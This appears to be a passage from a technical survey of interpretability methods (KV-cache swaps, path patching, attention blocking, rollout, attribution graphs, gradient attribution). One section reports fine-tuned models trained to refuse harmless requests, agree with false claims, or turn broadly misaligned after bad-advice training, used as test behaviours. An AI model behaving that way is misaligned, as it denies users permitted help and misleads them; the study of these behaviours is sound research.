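The 12 positions accounted for 93% of the effect of the whole row, and for the second number, 16 positions accounted for 85%. Replacing the 41 other positions had much less effect, even though there are more than three times as many of them, which makes them a useful control. The two partial effects add up to 77 places, more than the 70 for the whole row, so they are not separate shares of it. Swapping one dot at a time would give a lag curve, but it could miss information that is stored in several dots at once.

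### Testing sufficiency and necessity with two-way swaps

The cache, like a state, can be restored or corrupted. If putting the donor's cache into the recipient produces the donor's behaviour, that cache is sufficient for the behaviour in that setting. If putting the recipient's cache into the donor removes the behaviour, the donor's own cache was necessary for it.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, made both swaps between a base model and a fine-tuned copy of it, with the same text in both. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The experiment covered Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 12 fine-tuning tasks for each:

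- Four conventions: answering in German, writing only in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when asked for just a number.
- Four dispositions: agreeing with false claims, and general misalignment after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports.
- Four capabilities: extracting records in the data format JSON, parsing sentences into a formal structure, and converting Georgian or Hungarian spelling into pronunciation.

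The swap replaced the cached keys and values for all prompt tokens except the last, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and every generated token. Loos and Eberle sampled 20 answers per prompt, and each reported rate is based on 860 to 3,000 answers. As a check on the procedure, replacing a cache with an identical one from the same model should change nothing.

They sort the results roughly as follows:

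| | Fine-tuned model mostly loses the behaviour with the base cache | Fine-tuned model mostly keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model gains the behaviour with the fine-tuned cache | German, refusal, lowercase, misalignment, agreement with false claims; step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| Base model does not gain it | Misalignment in the Qwen models when the swap leaves out the last prompt token | JSON, sentence parsing, Georgian and Hungarian pronunciation |

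Most conventions and dispositions therefore depend on how the fine-tuned model processes the prompt, while most capabilities depend on its weights during the answer. Transfer was sometimes incomplete, and the lowercase convention reached only about 48% in Qwen2.5. After training on bad medical advice, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model did so 4.8% of the time with the fine-tuned model's cache, compared with 0% normally. The pronunciation tasks also partly transferred. Loos and Eberle note that other researchers have trained caches specifically to carry capabilities, so the other capabilities' failure to transfer is a result about ordinary fine-tuning, not a general limit of the cache.

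Whether the fine-tuned model's cache was necessary also depended on the learning rate used in fine-tuning. At the usual rate of 10⁻⁵, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 stopped answering in German when it used the base model's cache for all prompt tokens but the last. At 2 × 10⁻⁴, it still answered in German 86% of the time, so its own cache was no longer necessary. The fine-tuned cache was sufficient at every rate tested, making the base model answer in German in 78–97% of cases.

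### Template tokens with large effects

To find out where in the prompt the behaviour came from, Loos and Eberle took the first k positions from the donor's cache and increased k one token at a time. They measured the recipient's predictions on fixed text, namely an answer the donor had already written, and computed

> s(k) = D(base) / [ D(base) + D(fine-tuned) ]

D is the average KL divergence of the recipient's predictions from those of the named model. The score is 0 if the recipient's predictions match the base model's and 1 if they match the fine-tuned model's.

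In Qwen2.5, the score often jumped at a few tokens of the system prompt and the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The user's words usually changed it little. The last prompt token had a large effect on the dispositions, which fits the difference between the swaps with and without it. In Qwen3.5, giving the base model the fine-tuned model's cache up to the end of the user's message brought the score to only 0.02–0.17 for conventions and dispositions. Almost all of the shift came from the template tokens after that message. The tokens with large effects were the same in every training example, so fine-tuning may train the model to store the behaviour at positions that are always present.

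The size of a jump depends on the order of the swaps, because it measures what a token adds once all earlier entries come from the donor. A second copy of the same information would therefore appear to contribute nothing. The score can also move towards the middle when the predictions stop resembling those of either model. Qwen3.5 keeps a running summary instead of separate entries in 24 of its 32 layers, so the experiment replaced the whole summary there.

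### Following an edit through layers, keys and values

The experiments above replaced entries in all layers. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, traced the effects of a much smaller change. They asked Qwen3-4B to "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." When they increased the activation of one MLP neuron in layer 29 at the last token before the answer, the model's answer changed from 17 to 15.

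Both answers begin with the token "1", and Huang and Liu removed the edit before the model processed that token. The two runs therefore had the same text when the model chose the second digit, at a lag of one token from the edit. The edit came after the attention step in layer 29, so it could change the cache only at the edited position in layers 30 to 35 (the last layer, counting from 0). The saved caches differed only there. Swapping all the entries in these layers exactly reproduced the other run's predictions and answer. Swapping entries at the preceding position had no effect.

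They measured the effect of partial swaps by the log-probability of "7" minus that of "5". This margin was +0.390 without the edit and −0.030 with it, a total change of 0.420. Of the three pairs of layers they tested, swapping layers 32 and 33 had the largest effect, about 68% of the total in each direction. Within those two layers, the values alone accounted for about 54% of the total and the keys alone for about 14%. Most of the measured effect in these layers thus came from a change in the content that later attention retrieved, and a smaller part came from a change in how it weighted each position.

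Comparing the two directions by their answers alone is misleading. Inserting the original entries of any one pair of layers into the edited run restored 17, but inserting the edited entries into the original run never produced 15. For layers 32 and 33, the margin moved by almost the same amount in both directions. This shift changed only the edited run's answer because that run was 0.030 from a tie, while the original run was 0.390 away.

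This example illustrates a possible mechanism but does not show how often it occurs. Huang and Liu chose the prompt because it was the only one of 18 where an edit had changed the most likely answer. The original margin of 17 over 15 was only 0.390 on this prompt, compared with a median of 19.775 across the 18 prompts. With a new wording, a slightly larger edit lowered the margin from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer remained 17. The influence on the next token was similar in size, but a test that recorded only the answer would have missed it.

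### Rounding errors that persist in the cache

Even two caches for the same text can differ slightly. Computers round each step of a calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared generating text with a cache to recomputing the whole text for every new token. The experiments ran LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B on math problems in FP16, a 16-bit number format. The two texts differed in all 31,500 pairs of runs. In a smaller test with 32-bit numbers, no token changed.

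To locate the difference, Chodavarapu and Xu copied residual-stream states from the cached run into the uncached run at the first generated token. They measured recovery as the percentage by which this patching lowered the KL divergence between the two runs. Median recovery was −0.019% for single layers. Patching all layers together increased the divergence, with average recoveries of −2.56% to −5.34% in the three models. They conclude that the cause lies in the cache, but acknowledge that this is an argument by elimination and name direct cache patching as the most important next experiment.

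The argument by elimination is weak because the model computes keys and values from the residual stream. A failed residual-stream patch may have changed the wrong positions or ended too early. The uncached run recomputes every position at each step, so unless the experimenters reapplied the patch each time, its effect would have disappeared after one token. Recovery over the 32 tokens they tested would then be close to zero wherever the difference arose. The size of the divergence is also unclear, because they report an average KL above 10 in the main comparison but about 0.11 in the comparison with 32-bit numbers. The larger figure may include many predictions made after the two texts had diverged.

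Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, ran the direct test in a related setting, comparing a cache built one token at a time with one built from the same tokens in a single pass. The model was a 14-billion-parameter descendant of Qwen2.5 that always chose the most likely token. Of 200 continuations, 166 differed when the model used the 16-bit format BF16, and none differed when it used 32-bit numbers.

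Lorup then swapped the complete caches, covering all 48 layers, in both directions. In all 24 selected cases where the continuations differed, each run produced exactly the continuation that the other run had originally produced. A later version of the model gave the same result in all 43 cases, which he had chosen without knowing whether the continuations would differ. In 13 cases where the original continuations were identical, the swap did not produce a new one. The cache was therefore enough to determine which continuation the model wrote, though the experiment did not separate the effects of different layers or positions, or of keys and values.

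In Lorup's main comparison, the two continuations first differed a median of 88 tokens after they began. Their text was identical until then, so a small numerical difference had persisted within the network over that distance. The same problem can affect other cache experiments, because a single pass through a finished text recovers the states from generation only up to rounding error, and with 16-bit numbers that error can eventually change the output. Experimenters should build the donor and recipient caches in the same way, and check that two caches built identically give the same continuation.

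### Incoherent output from mismatched caches

A swap can also combine states that the model would never produce together. Sun and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the persona of a terse nurse and, after each generated token, replaced its cache with one from a run with the persona of an anxious programming student. They counted words and phrases typical of the student and measured the share of distinct words in the output, which falls when the text becomes repetitive.

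Replacing all layers gave 24.8 student markers per 100 words, but also phrases such as "three months, three months, three months". The share of distinct words was 0.65. Replacing only layers 9 to 20 gave 15.5 markers and a share of 0.77. With layers 21 to 31, the share fell to 0.39. The markers include "um" and "oh no", so broken text could be counted as evidence of the student's persona. The comparison also rests on ten short answers per condition, all to the same question about a sourdough starter.

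The student had generated its own answer, so the inserted cache was computed from words that did not appear in the recipient's text. Sun and colleagues repeated the swap with the same tokens in both runs. The share of distinct words was then 0.60 for layers 9 to 20 and 0.57 for all layers, so the difference in text cannot be the only cause of the repetition. They do not determine the mechanism.

Loos and Eberle found that most of their swaps left the answers coherent. The main exception was sentence parsing when the fine-tuned model used the base model's entries for both the prompt and the generated tokens. Between 17% and 41% of answers then ended in repetition, depending on the model. Losing the parsing ability under this swap does not show that the fine-tuned model normally relies on information in its cache, because the swap may have disrupted generation more generally. Measuring predictions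 on fixed text prevents repetition from building up, but the combination of states can be just as unnatural.

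## Separating direct reads from relays

To find out how much of a total effect came from direct reads and how much from relays, an experimenter has to let the change travel along some routes and block the others. Path patching is the most general way to do this.

### Path patching as an algorithm

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used path patching to test whether one attention head, the sender, affects another component, the receiver, without passing through any head in between. The procedure has four steps:

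1. Run the model on an original and an altered text, and save the activations.
2. Run it on the original text with the sender's output from the altered run. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, but recompute the MLPs and normalization.
3. Record what the receiver computes in this run.
4. Run the original text once more, inserting only the recorded value at the receiver. The change in the output is the effect of the path from sender to receiver.

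Ordinary patching would not isolate this path. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if head A affects component C, the result looks the same whether C reads A directly or reads a component B that has read A.

The KV cache is a convenient way to do the same thing for token positions. The experimenter runs the model on fixed text with and without a change to the source state, and saves all the keys and values from both runs. The model then recomputes the reading position using a cache that mixes entries from the two runs. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter takes only the source position's entries from the changed run, and to measure the relayed effect, only the entries between the source and the reading position.

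*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extends the method to any set of paths by writing out the network's full equation and giving each path its own copy of the input. The toy example becomes y = 0.4a₁ + 0.6(0.5a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are copies of a. Setting only a₁ to 1 gives the direct effect of 0.4, and setting only a₂ to 1 gives the relayed effect of 0.3.

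### Too many paths, and effects that do not add up

A real model has far too many paths to test one by one. Suppose there are n layers above the source state and the lag is k. A path with r attention steps uses r of the n layers and stops at r − 1 of the k − 1 positions in between, so the number of such paths is

> C(n, r) × C(k − 1, r − 1)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. In the earlier example with 20 layers and a lag of 100, there are about 5.5 million paths with two stops, compared with 18,810 with one. The total for all values of r is about 5 × 10²¹, even without dividing the layers into heads. Experimenters therefore test groups of paths, such as all direct reads or all relays through a particular comma.

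The effects of these groups need not sum to the total effect, partly because attention weights compete. Consider a head at the reading position that attends equally to a source, a relay and a neutral position, with values of 1 at the source and the relay and 0 at the neutral position. A change at the source multiplies the exponential of the source's attention score by 4. The relay passes the change on, so the relay's score rises by the same amount.

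| Entries that change | Weight on source | Weight on relay | Head's output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | – |
| Source only | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Relay only | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Both | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.22 |

The separate direct and relay effects add up to 0.33, but the total effect is 0.22. Each separate effect is 75% of the total, so it is better to report all three effects, along with the difference between the total and the sum of the other two, than to report shares.

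### Testing whether a set of paths is enough

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use path patching to test explanations. They keep the original input on the paths included in an explanation, put an unrelated input on all the others, and measure how much the model's loss changes.

The main example was induction in a two-layer model with attention but no MLPs. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model can predict "athan" by finding the token that followed the first "N". In the standard explanation, a head in the first layer copies the identity of "N" to the position of "athan". At the second "N", a head in the next layer attends to a position that follows an "N" and copies the token there. The first "N" therefore acts through a relay, changing where the later head attends rather than what it copies.

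On ordinary web text, this explanation accounted for only 28.2% of what the model's two induction heads did, where 0% means doing no better than treating the heads as irrelevant and 100% means reproducing the loss on every token. The score rose to 48.6% when Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues included paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position, and to 55.2% when the second-layer heads could also use several recent tokens to find a match. One of the two heads also tended to repeat earlier tokens regardless of what came before them, and including the paths for this raised the score to 73.5%. The standard relay exists, but most of the behaviour in this small model depended on additional paths.

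A high score shows that a set of paths is sufficient, but other paths may contribute too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among identical voters, where any majority predicts the result perfectly. If a direct read and several relays all carry the same name, the direct read alone may score 100%. Paths that cancel each other out can also seem unimportant as a group.

### Blocking attention edges

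A simpler intervention is to stop chosen positions from attending to the source by setting their attention scores for it to minus infinity, which makes those attention weights zero. Doing this at the reading position in every layer removes all direct reads but leaves relays intact, because the positions in between can still read the source.

*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this to study how models handle facts that change. In one prompt, the creator of the character Abe Sapien was first Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, and then Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. The model had to give the employer of either the current creator or the one in the earlier records.

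In 600 cases of this kind, they hid the outdated records from the question and answer tokens, which blocked direct reads. In another condition, they also recomputed all the later states with those records hidden, so that no relay could carry the old information. In a third, they kept the later states but closed the gap left by the hidden records, to check whether a change of position matters. The table gives the accuracy on questions about the earlier records:

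| Model | Nothing blocked | Direct reads blocked | Direct reads and relays blocked | Direct reads blocked, gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 74.0% | 32.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8% | 80.2% | 60.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0% | 82.3% | 44.8% | 82.2% |

With direct reads blocked, the models still answered most questions, and removing the relays lowered accuracy by another 20 to 41 percentage points. Closing the gap made almost no difference, so the drop came from losing the content of the later states. Xu and colleagues found that direct reads usually carry most of the effect of a piece of the prompt. The two results are compatible, because relays may matter more when direct reads are unavailable. Recomputing the later states while leaving the old records readable would show how much the relays add in normal use.

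The relayed information could also cause errors. Removing it raised accuracy on questions about the current facts from 86.3% to 93.7% in Qwen3-4B and from 84.2% to 95.7% in Qwen3-32B.

Relays preserved much less in a test with successive versions of Wikipedia articles. Hiding the earlier versions lowered the share of complete answers from 68.3% to 14.1% in Qwen3.8-27B and from 54.9% to 10.4% in Gemma 4 26B-A4B. When those versions were deleted and the cache was recomputed, the shares were 21.3% and 22.2%, respectively, so the later states computed before the deletion offered no advantage. Perhaps relays can preserve a link between two names but not the details of a long passage.

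The result also depends on the output the experimenter measures. In another test, a record gave a duration of 12 hours, and a later record changed the number to 18 and referred back to the first record for the unit. Blocking the whole first record made all eight models favour the new value over the old one more strongly. But six gave fewer complete answers, because they left out the unit, got it wrong or failed to stop writing. Blocking only the old number preserved all 60 answers in every model.

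Blocking an edge also shifts its attention weight to other positions. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this in the duration test by hiding the same number of tokens in an irrelevant note.

### Ambiguous words resolved later

Edge blocking could help explain how models interpret words whose meaning becomes clear only later. In "The bank was steep", the word "steep" shows that "bank" means a riverside, but causal masking prevents the model from updating its states at "bank". In *Mechanistic Insights into Deferred Semantic Drift in LLMs*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the reinterpretation happens at later tokens. They analysed attention pathways and traced the information used there to the value vector at the ambiguous word. They also changed activations to shift the model's output towards a literal or a metaphorical reading.

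The effect of the ambiguous word would then depend on what follows it. A lag curve could stay low until the clarifying word and then rise. Changing an activation shows that it can affect the interpretation, but not by which route. Blocking all later reads of the ambiguous word except those at the clarifying word would test whether the information passes through the clarifying word.

### Letting the source drop out of the cache

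DeLise and Cromelin's code-word test isolates relays by removing the source. They processed each prompt one token at a time and kept only the latest 512 positions in the cache. Once the source had dropped out, only the states of later tokens could preserve its information.

Each prompt contained a secret code, then filler text, then a request for the code. DeLise and Cromelin compared the model's scores for four possible answers, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. They ran 100 trials for each model and distance. As a control, the model received only the last 512 tokens of the text and computed their states from scratch.

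When the last token of the prompt could just still read the code, all five models were right every time, while the control averaged 24.4%. The code then moved one token further away, out of reach of the last token. In a second experiment, a longer phrase introduced the code. The table shows accuracy by how many tokens at the end of the prompt could no longer read the code:

| Model | Last token, short phrase | Last token, long phrase | Last nine tokens, long phrase |
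|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32% | 30% | Near chance |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47% | 35% | Near chance |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer (30B) | 100% | 98% | 96% |

A model needs little memory to succeed when only the last token is cut off from the code. Most of the question's tokens could still read the code when the model processed them, so one of them could have retrieved it for the last token. Even so, the smallest model did little better than chance. This is probably not a general effect of removing early tokens, since the same model scored 100% when the start of the prompt had also left the cache.

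In a third, harder test of the relays, the prompt began with a notice that the code would follow a particular marker. Next came 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler, then the marker and the code, more filler, and finally the question. In the hardest trials, the code had been out of the cache for at least 32 tokens by the end of the prompt, so the model had lost access to it before the question began. The filler tokens therefore had to carry the code before the question indicated that it would be needed.

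When the filler before the marker was shorter than the cache, Muse Glimmer averaged 95.4% in these trials and Mistral 54.2%. When the filler was at least as long as the cache, the instruction about the marker had also left the cache before the code appeared. Glimmer then averaged 62.9% and Mistral 39.9%, while the other three models stayed close to chance.

Glimmer and Mistral are also the only two of the five models whose published designs use sliding windows. Training with a window may therefore teach a model to relay information, but the five models differ in many other ways, including size. A wrong answer does not prove that the information was gone, because a state can contain information that the model fails to use. An experimenter could find which filler tokens carried the code by swapping those tokens' cache entries between prompts with different codes.

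### Multiplying attention weights

Some methods estimate the contribution of every path from attention weights alone, without an intervention. The best known are attention rollout and attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed. Both average the weights over the heads in each layer and allow for the residual stream by mixing in an equal share of each position's own state:

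> A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Rollout combines each layer's matrix of average attention weights with the identity matrix, then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. This multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products. Flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the largest amount that could pass from the source to the reading position.

Suppose a relay gives the source a mixed weight of 0.3 in layer 1. In layer 2, the reading position gives the relay 0.25 and the source 0.1. Rollout assigns 0.1 to the direct read and 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 to the relay, for a total of 0.175. Flow allows 0.1 directly and 0.25 through the relay, the smaller of that path's two capacities, for a total of 0.35.

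Abnar and Zuidema compared these scores with the effect of blanking out each input word in a six-layer model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the raw weights in the last layer, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In a larger model that classified sentiment, none of the three had a correlation with gradients above 0.14.

Neither model used causal masking. Abnar and Zuidema warn that masking would bias both methods towards early tokens, because more positions can read them, and recommend correcting for this. The compute needed for flow grows with the fourth power of the text's length. *AtMan* (2023) rejects flow as too computationally demanding for large language models and notes that rollout ignores the model's output.

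Rollout does better at predicting average patterns. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) replaces the fixed half share with one measured for each layer, and compares the result with gradients averaged over 1,000 texts. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, reports correlations of 0.88 to 0.98 for this approach. These correlations support using rollout to describe how influence typically varies with position, but not to explain a particular prediction.

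Multiplying attention weights to explain a particular prediction leaves out the values that the heads transfer and everything the MLPs do to them. It also treats the weights as fixed, so it misses any influence a source has by changing where a later head attends. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) concludes that such methods show routing rather than a token's influence on the prediction. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) limits its claims about influence to the rollout calculation.

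### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

Attribution graphs take values and MLPs into account. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaced a model's MLPs with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a small number of active features. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as a particular name. The graph has a node for each active feature, and each edge shows how much one feature contributes to another.

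To calculate the edges, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values for the prompt. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features. An edge between two token positions adds up all routes through attention heads, including chains of heads that go through an intermediate position without passing through another feature, so it is not necessarily a direct read.

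When the attention weights are frozen, the attribution graph leaves out what caused them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but it does not show why the model attended to that word. It also omits the influence of the first "Aunt", which presumably helped by marking "Sally" as the name that followed it. Ameisen and colleagues write that this omission makes some of their graphs "essentially useless".

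The same problem affects any lag curve calculated with frozen attention. The source may appear to have no influence at a lag where it determines which earlier token the model reads. Comparing the effect of an actual change to the source with and without frozen attention weights would show how much influence the curve misses.

### Explaining where attention looks

Since 2025, several groups have developed ways to attribute the attention scores themselves. A score is a product of the state at the reading position and the state at the position it reads, so it can be split into contributions from pairs of features:

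> score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ M gⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here fᵢ and gⱼ are feature directions at the reading position and the earlier position, aᵢ and bⱼ are their strengths, and M combines the head's query and key matrices. The formula omits rotary position encoding and the scaling by √d.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this to the graphs. They used features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that decompose an activation into a few active directions out of many. They placed features at every layer so that each edge crosses only one attention layer and a chain of heads appears as several edges. They could then measure how much each head contributed to an edge.

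In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads gave "Sally" high attention scores partly because a feature for the names of aunts and uncles was active on that token. Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the keys of the most important heads and left the values unchanged. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". The change could affect the output only by altering where these heads attended, so the experiment isolates the influence that is left out when attention patterns are frozen.

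This result required changing between 3% and 10% of all heads. Freezing the attention of the other heads cut the number needed by more than half, which suggests that later heads normally compensate for the changes.

Scores explain only part of an attention weight, because a position can also gain weight when the scores of other positions fall. Kamath and colleagues can list the contributions at every position but have no automatic way to find the important competitors. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) includes competition by taking the derivative of the weights. If w(t, s) is the weight on position s, c(s) is how much the value there contributes to the chosen output, and c̄ is the weighted average of c over all positions, then a small rise in the score for s changes the output at a rate of

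> w(t, s) × [ c(s) − c̄ ]

More attention to s therefore helps only if the value at s contributes more than the average. Like any gradient, this estimate can be wrong for large changes.

Other methods look for the signals that produce the scores. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) identify the small part of the residual stream that causes a head to attend from one token to another. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a later version that traces these signals back from head to head in a single run, without patching or transcoders. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds matching features in queries and keys without training an SAE, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the query and key matrices into interacting parts. These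 methods can identify which heads and signals to change in a path-patching experiment, but none of them directly gives the size of an effect at a particular lag.

### How the balance changes with distance

Two theoretical results describe how direct reads and relays change as a text grows. Chowdhury derived the influence of each position on the last one in an untrained model. Random queries and keys give nearly uniform attention, so position i puts a weight of about 1/i on itself and on each earlier position. Suppose attention supplies a share α of each layer's output and the residual stream supplies the rest. In a long text, the influence of a token at a fraction x of the way through, over L layers, is

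> Σ C(L, r) αʳ (1 − α)^(L−r) × (ln 1/x)^(r−1) / (r − 1)!, with the sum over r from 1 to L

Each term is the contribution of paths with r attention steps. For direct reads, r is 1 and the last factor is 1, so they are equally strong from every position. Paths with more steps contribute more influence from early tokens, because that influence has more later positions to pass through. The last token also influences itself through the residual stream. Influence is therefore strong at both ends of the text and weak in the middle.

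The formula implies that relays dominate in deep untrained models. With 24 layers and α = 0.5, direct reads contribute about 1.4 millionths of the total, and paths with 12 steps contribute the most. Chowdhury's predicted curve had a rank correlation of 0.99 with gradients in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model. The trained model's gradients had the same overall shape but also sharp peaks, some at document boundaries. The formula cannot predict these peaks because it covers only influence through values and leaves out influence through attention scores, which vanishes in an untrained model.

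Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, studied how fast a model forgets its prompt. He followed two different prompts with the same fixed text and measured the difference between the resulting states t tokens later. For a prompt of P tokens and a model with L layers, he proved that this difference shrinks at least as fast as

> P (log t)^(L−1) / t

up to a constant, provided that attention scores are bounded and the states do not come too close to zero before normalization. The factor P/t comes from direct reads, since the prompt makes up an ever smaller share of the text. Relays add the logarithms. After the first layer, the difference at position j is at most proportional to 1/j. If a head in the next layer averages over these positions, the result is proportional to (log t)/t, and each further layer can add another factor of log t.

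For trained models, the bound applies only at lengths far beyond those Xiang tested. He found that the difference fell roughly as a power of t. In layer 11 of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, each doubling of the distance left about 78% of the difference before training and 63% after.

Xiang also split the attention output at each later position into what came from the prompt (direct) and what came from the text after the prompt (relayed). Before training, the relayed part accounted for 73% to 97% of the squared difference at the longest distances, depending on the layer. This range excludes the first layer, where relays are impossible. After training, the figure was 41% to 56%, but the direct and relayed parts partly cancelled each other and their sum shrank faster than either part, so these percentages are not shares of the total effect. Some of the relayed part may not be relayed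 information, because attention that moves away from the prompt has to go to the later text.

Xiang tested whether the prompt's shrinking share of attention causes the forgetting by raising the prompt's attention scores as the text grew. In layer 11 of the trained model, about 84% of the difference then remained after each doubling of the distance, compared with 64% without the boost. When the same boost was applied to the start of the later text, 69% remained. Boosting the prompt also made the model worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity by 16%, so it changed more than the rate of forgetting.

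## Gradients across positions

Gradients can estimate a patching map for all layers and positions without a separate run for each source state. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as an earlier activation changes. Neural network training software can compute it for every activation in a single backward pass, which works from the output back to the input.

### Attribution patching

Let f(h) be the output Y at the reading position t + k when the source state h(l, t) has the value h. Replacing h with h′ has the exact effect f(h′) − f(h). Taylor's theorem expands the first term as

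> f(h′) = f(h) + (h′ − h)ᵀ ∂f/∂h + higher-order terms

Attribution patching drops the higher-order terms and estimates the effect as the activation difference times the gradient:

> E(k) ≈ (h′ − h)ᵀ ∂Y(t + k)/∂h(l, t)

The gradient comes from the unmodified run. Suppose the state at "Anna" is (2, 1), the state at "David" is (0, 1.5), and the gradient of the "she" minus "he" logit difference is (0.3, 0.4). The patch changes the state by (−2, 0.5), so its estimated effect is −2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.4.

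By the chain rule, the gradient sums the contributions of all paths from the source to the output. In the toy example with three numbers, the derivative of y with respect to a is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, the total effect. Blocking the gradient at the positions in between leaves 0.4, the direct effect. Both estimates are exact here because the system is linear.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied the method in detail in *AtP*. Each pair of texts requires two forward passes, to get the two sets of activations, and one backward pass, almost regardless of how many activations are scored. Exact patching requires a run for each activation, and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt.

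The saving is smaller for lag curves. A backward pass starts from one output, so it estimates the effects of all sources on only one reading position. For a 60-layer model and a 100-token text, estimating every lag curve takes about 100 backward passes, compared with 6,000 patched runs. For a single source, there is no reason to approximate, because one patched run gives the exact lag curve.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to rank components and then patching the highest-ranked ones exactly. The exact patching reveals any component whose effect was overestimated. A component whose effect was wrongly estimated as near zero never gets patched, so the researchers focused on the causes of these false negatives.

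### Saturated attention

One cause of error in gradient estimates is saturation. Suppose a head chooses between two positions with attention scores of 10 and 0. The softmax gives the first position a weight w of 0.99995. The derivative of w with respect to that position's score is w(1 − w), or about 0.000045, because w is already close to its maximum of 1. If a patch lowers the score by 10, the estimated drop in w is therefore only 0.00045. But the patch makes the two scores equal, so w actually falls to 0.5.

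| Change in the first score | Actual change in its weight | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 0 | −0.49995 | −0.00045 |
| From 0 to 10 | +0.49995 | +2.5 |

The estimate is about 1,100 times too small in one direction and five times too large in the other, where it exceeds the largest possible change in a weight. So corrupting a state and restoring it can give very different gradient estimates even when the exact effects are equal and opposite. The same problem arises when a head currently ignores a source, as in the head that Xu and colleagues constructed.

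Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the original state to its replacement:

> E(k) = (h′ − h)ᵀ × average of ∂Y(t + k)/∂h at h + α(h′ − h), for α from 0 to 1

The formula is exact for a single state if the average is continuous, but in practice experimenters average over a few points. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, write that 5 to 10 are usually enough. In the example above, a simple average over five evenly spaced scores from 10 to 0 estimates the fall at 0.65, and an average over ten estimates it at 0.57. Giving the two endpoints half weight lowers the five-point estimate to 0.51, close to the true value of 0.5.

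Integrating separately for every source would lose most of the speed, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso moved all the activations part of the way at each step. Each score then describes a component's share of a joint change, which may differ from the effect of patching that component alone.

The method AtP\*, which Kramár and colleagues proposed, handles saturation differently. It recalculates the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and uses the gradient only for what happens after that:

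> estimated effect = Σ (new weight − old weight) × ∂Y/∂weight

In the example, the correction gives the right change in weight, −0.5. Applying it to all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. On a prompt asking Pythia-12B for Barcelona's country, it greatly reduced the number of important queries and keys that the gradient missed. However, it corrects only the first softmax after the patch. If the information then goes through a relay, the attention weights of the head that reads the relay are still approximated linearly.

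### Cancellation between paths

Gradient estimates can also miss an effect when two large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a direct read raises a logit by 1.00 and a relay lowers it by 0.95, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the relay by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small.

AtP\* uses a procedure called GradDrop to reduce cancellation between positive and negative contributions. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that a relay passes through removes the negative contribution and leaves the positive one.

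In Pythia-12B, GradDrop corrected the most serious misses among neurons. Of the three that Kramár and colleagues highlight, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation, and the third had no direct effect. Among neurons with a direct effect, the typical ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77. GradDrop helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, because contributions that cancel on one prompt often do not cancel on another.

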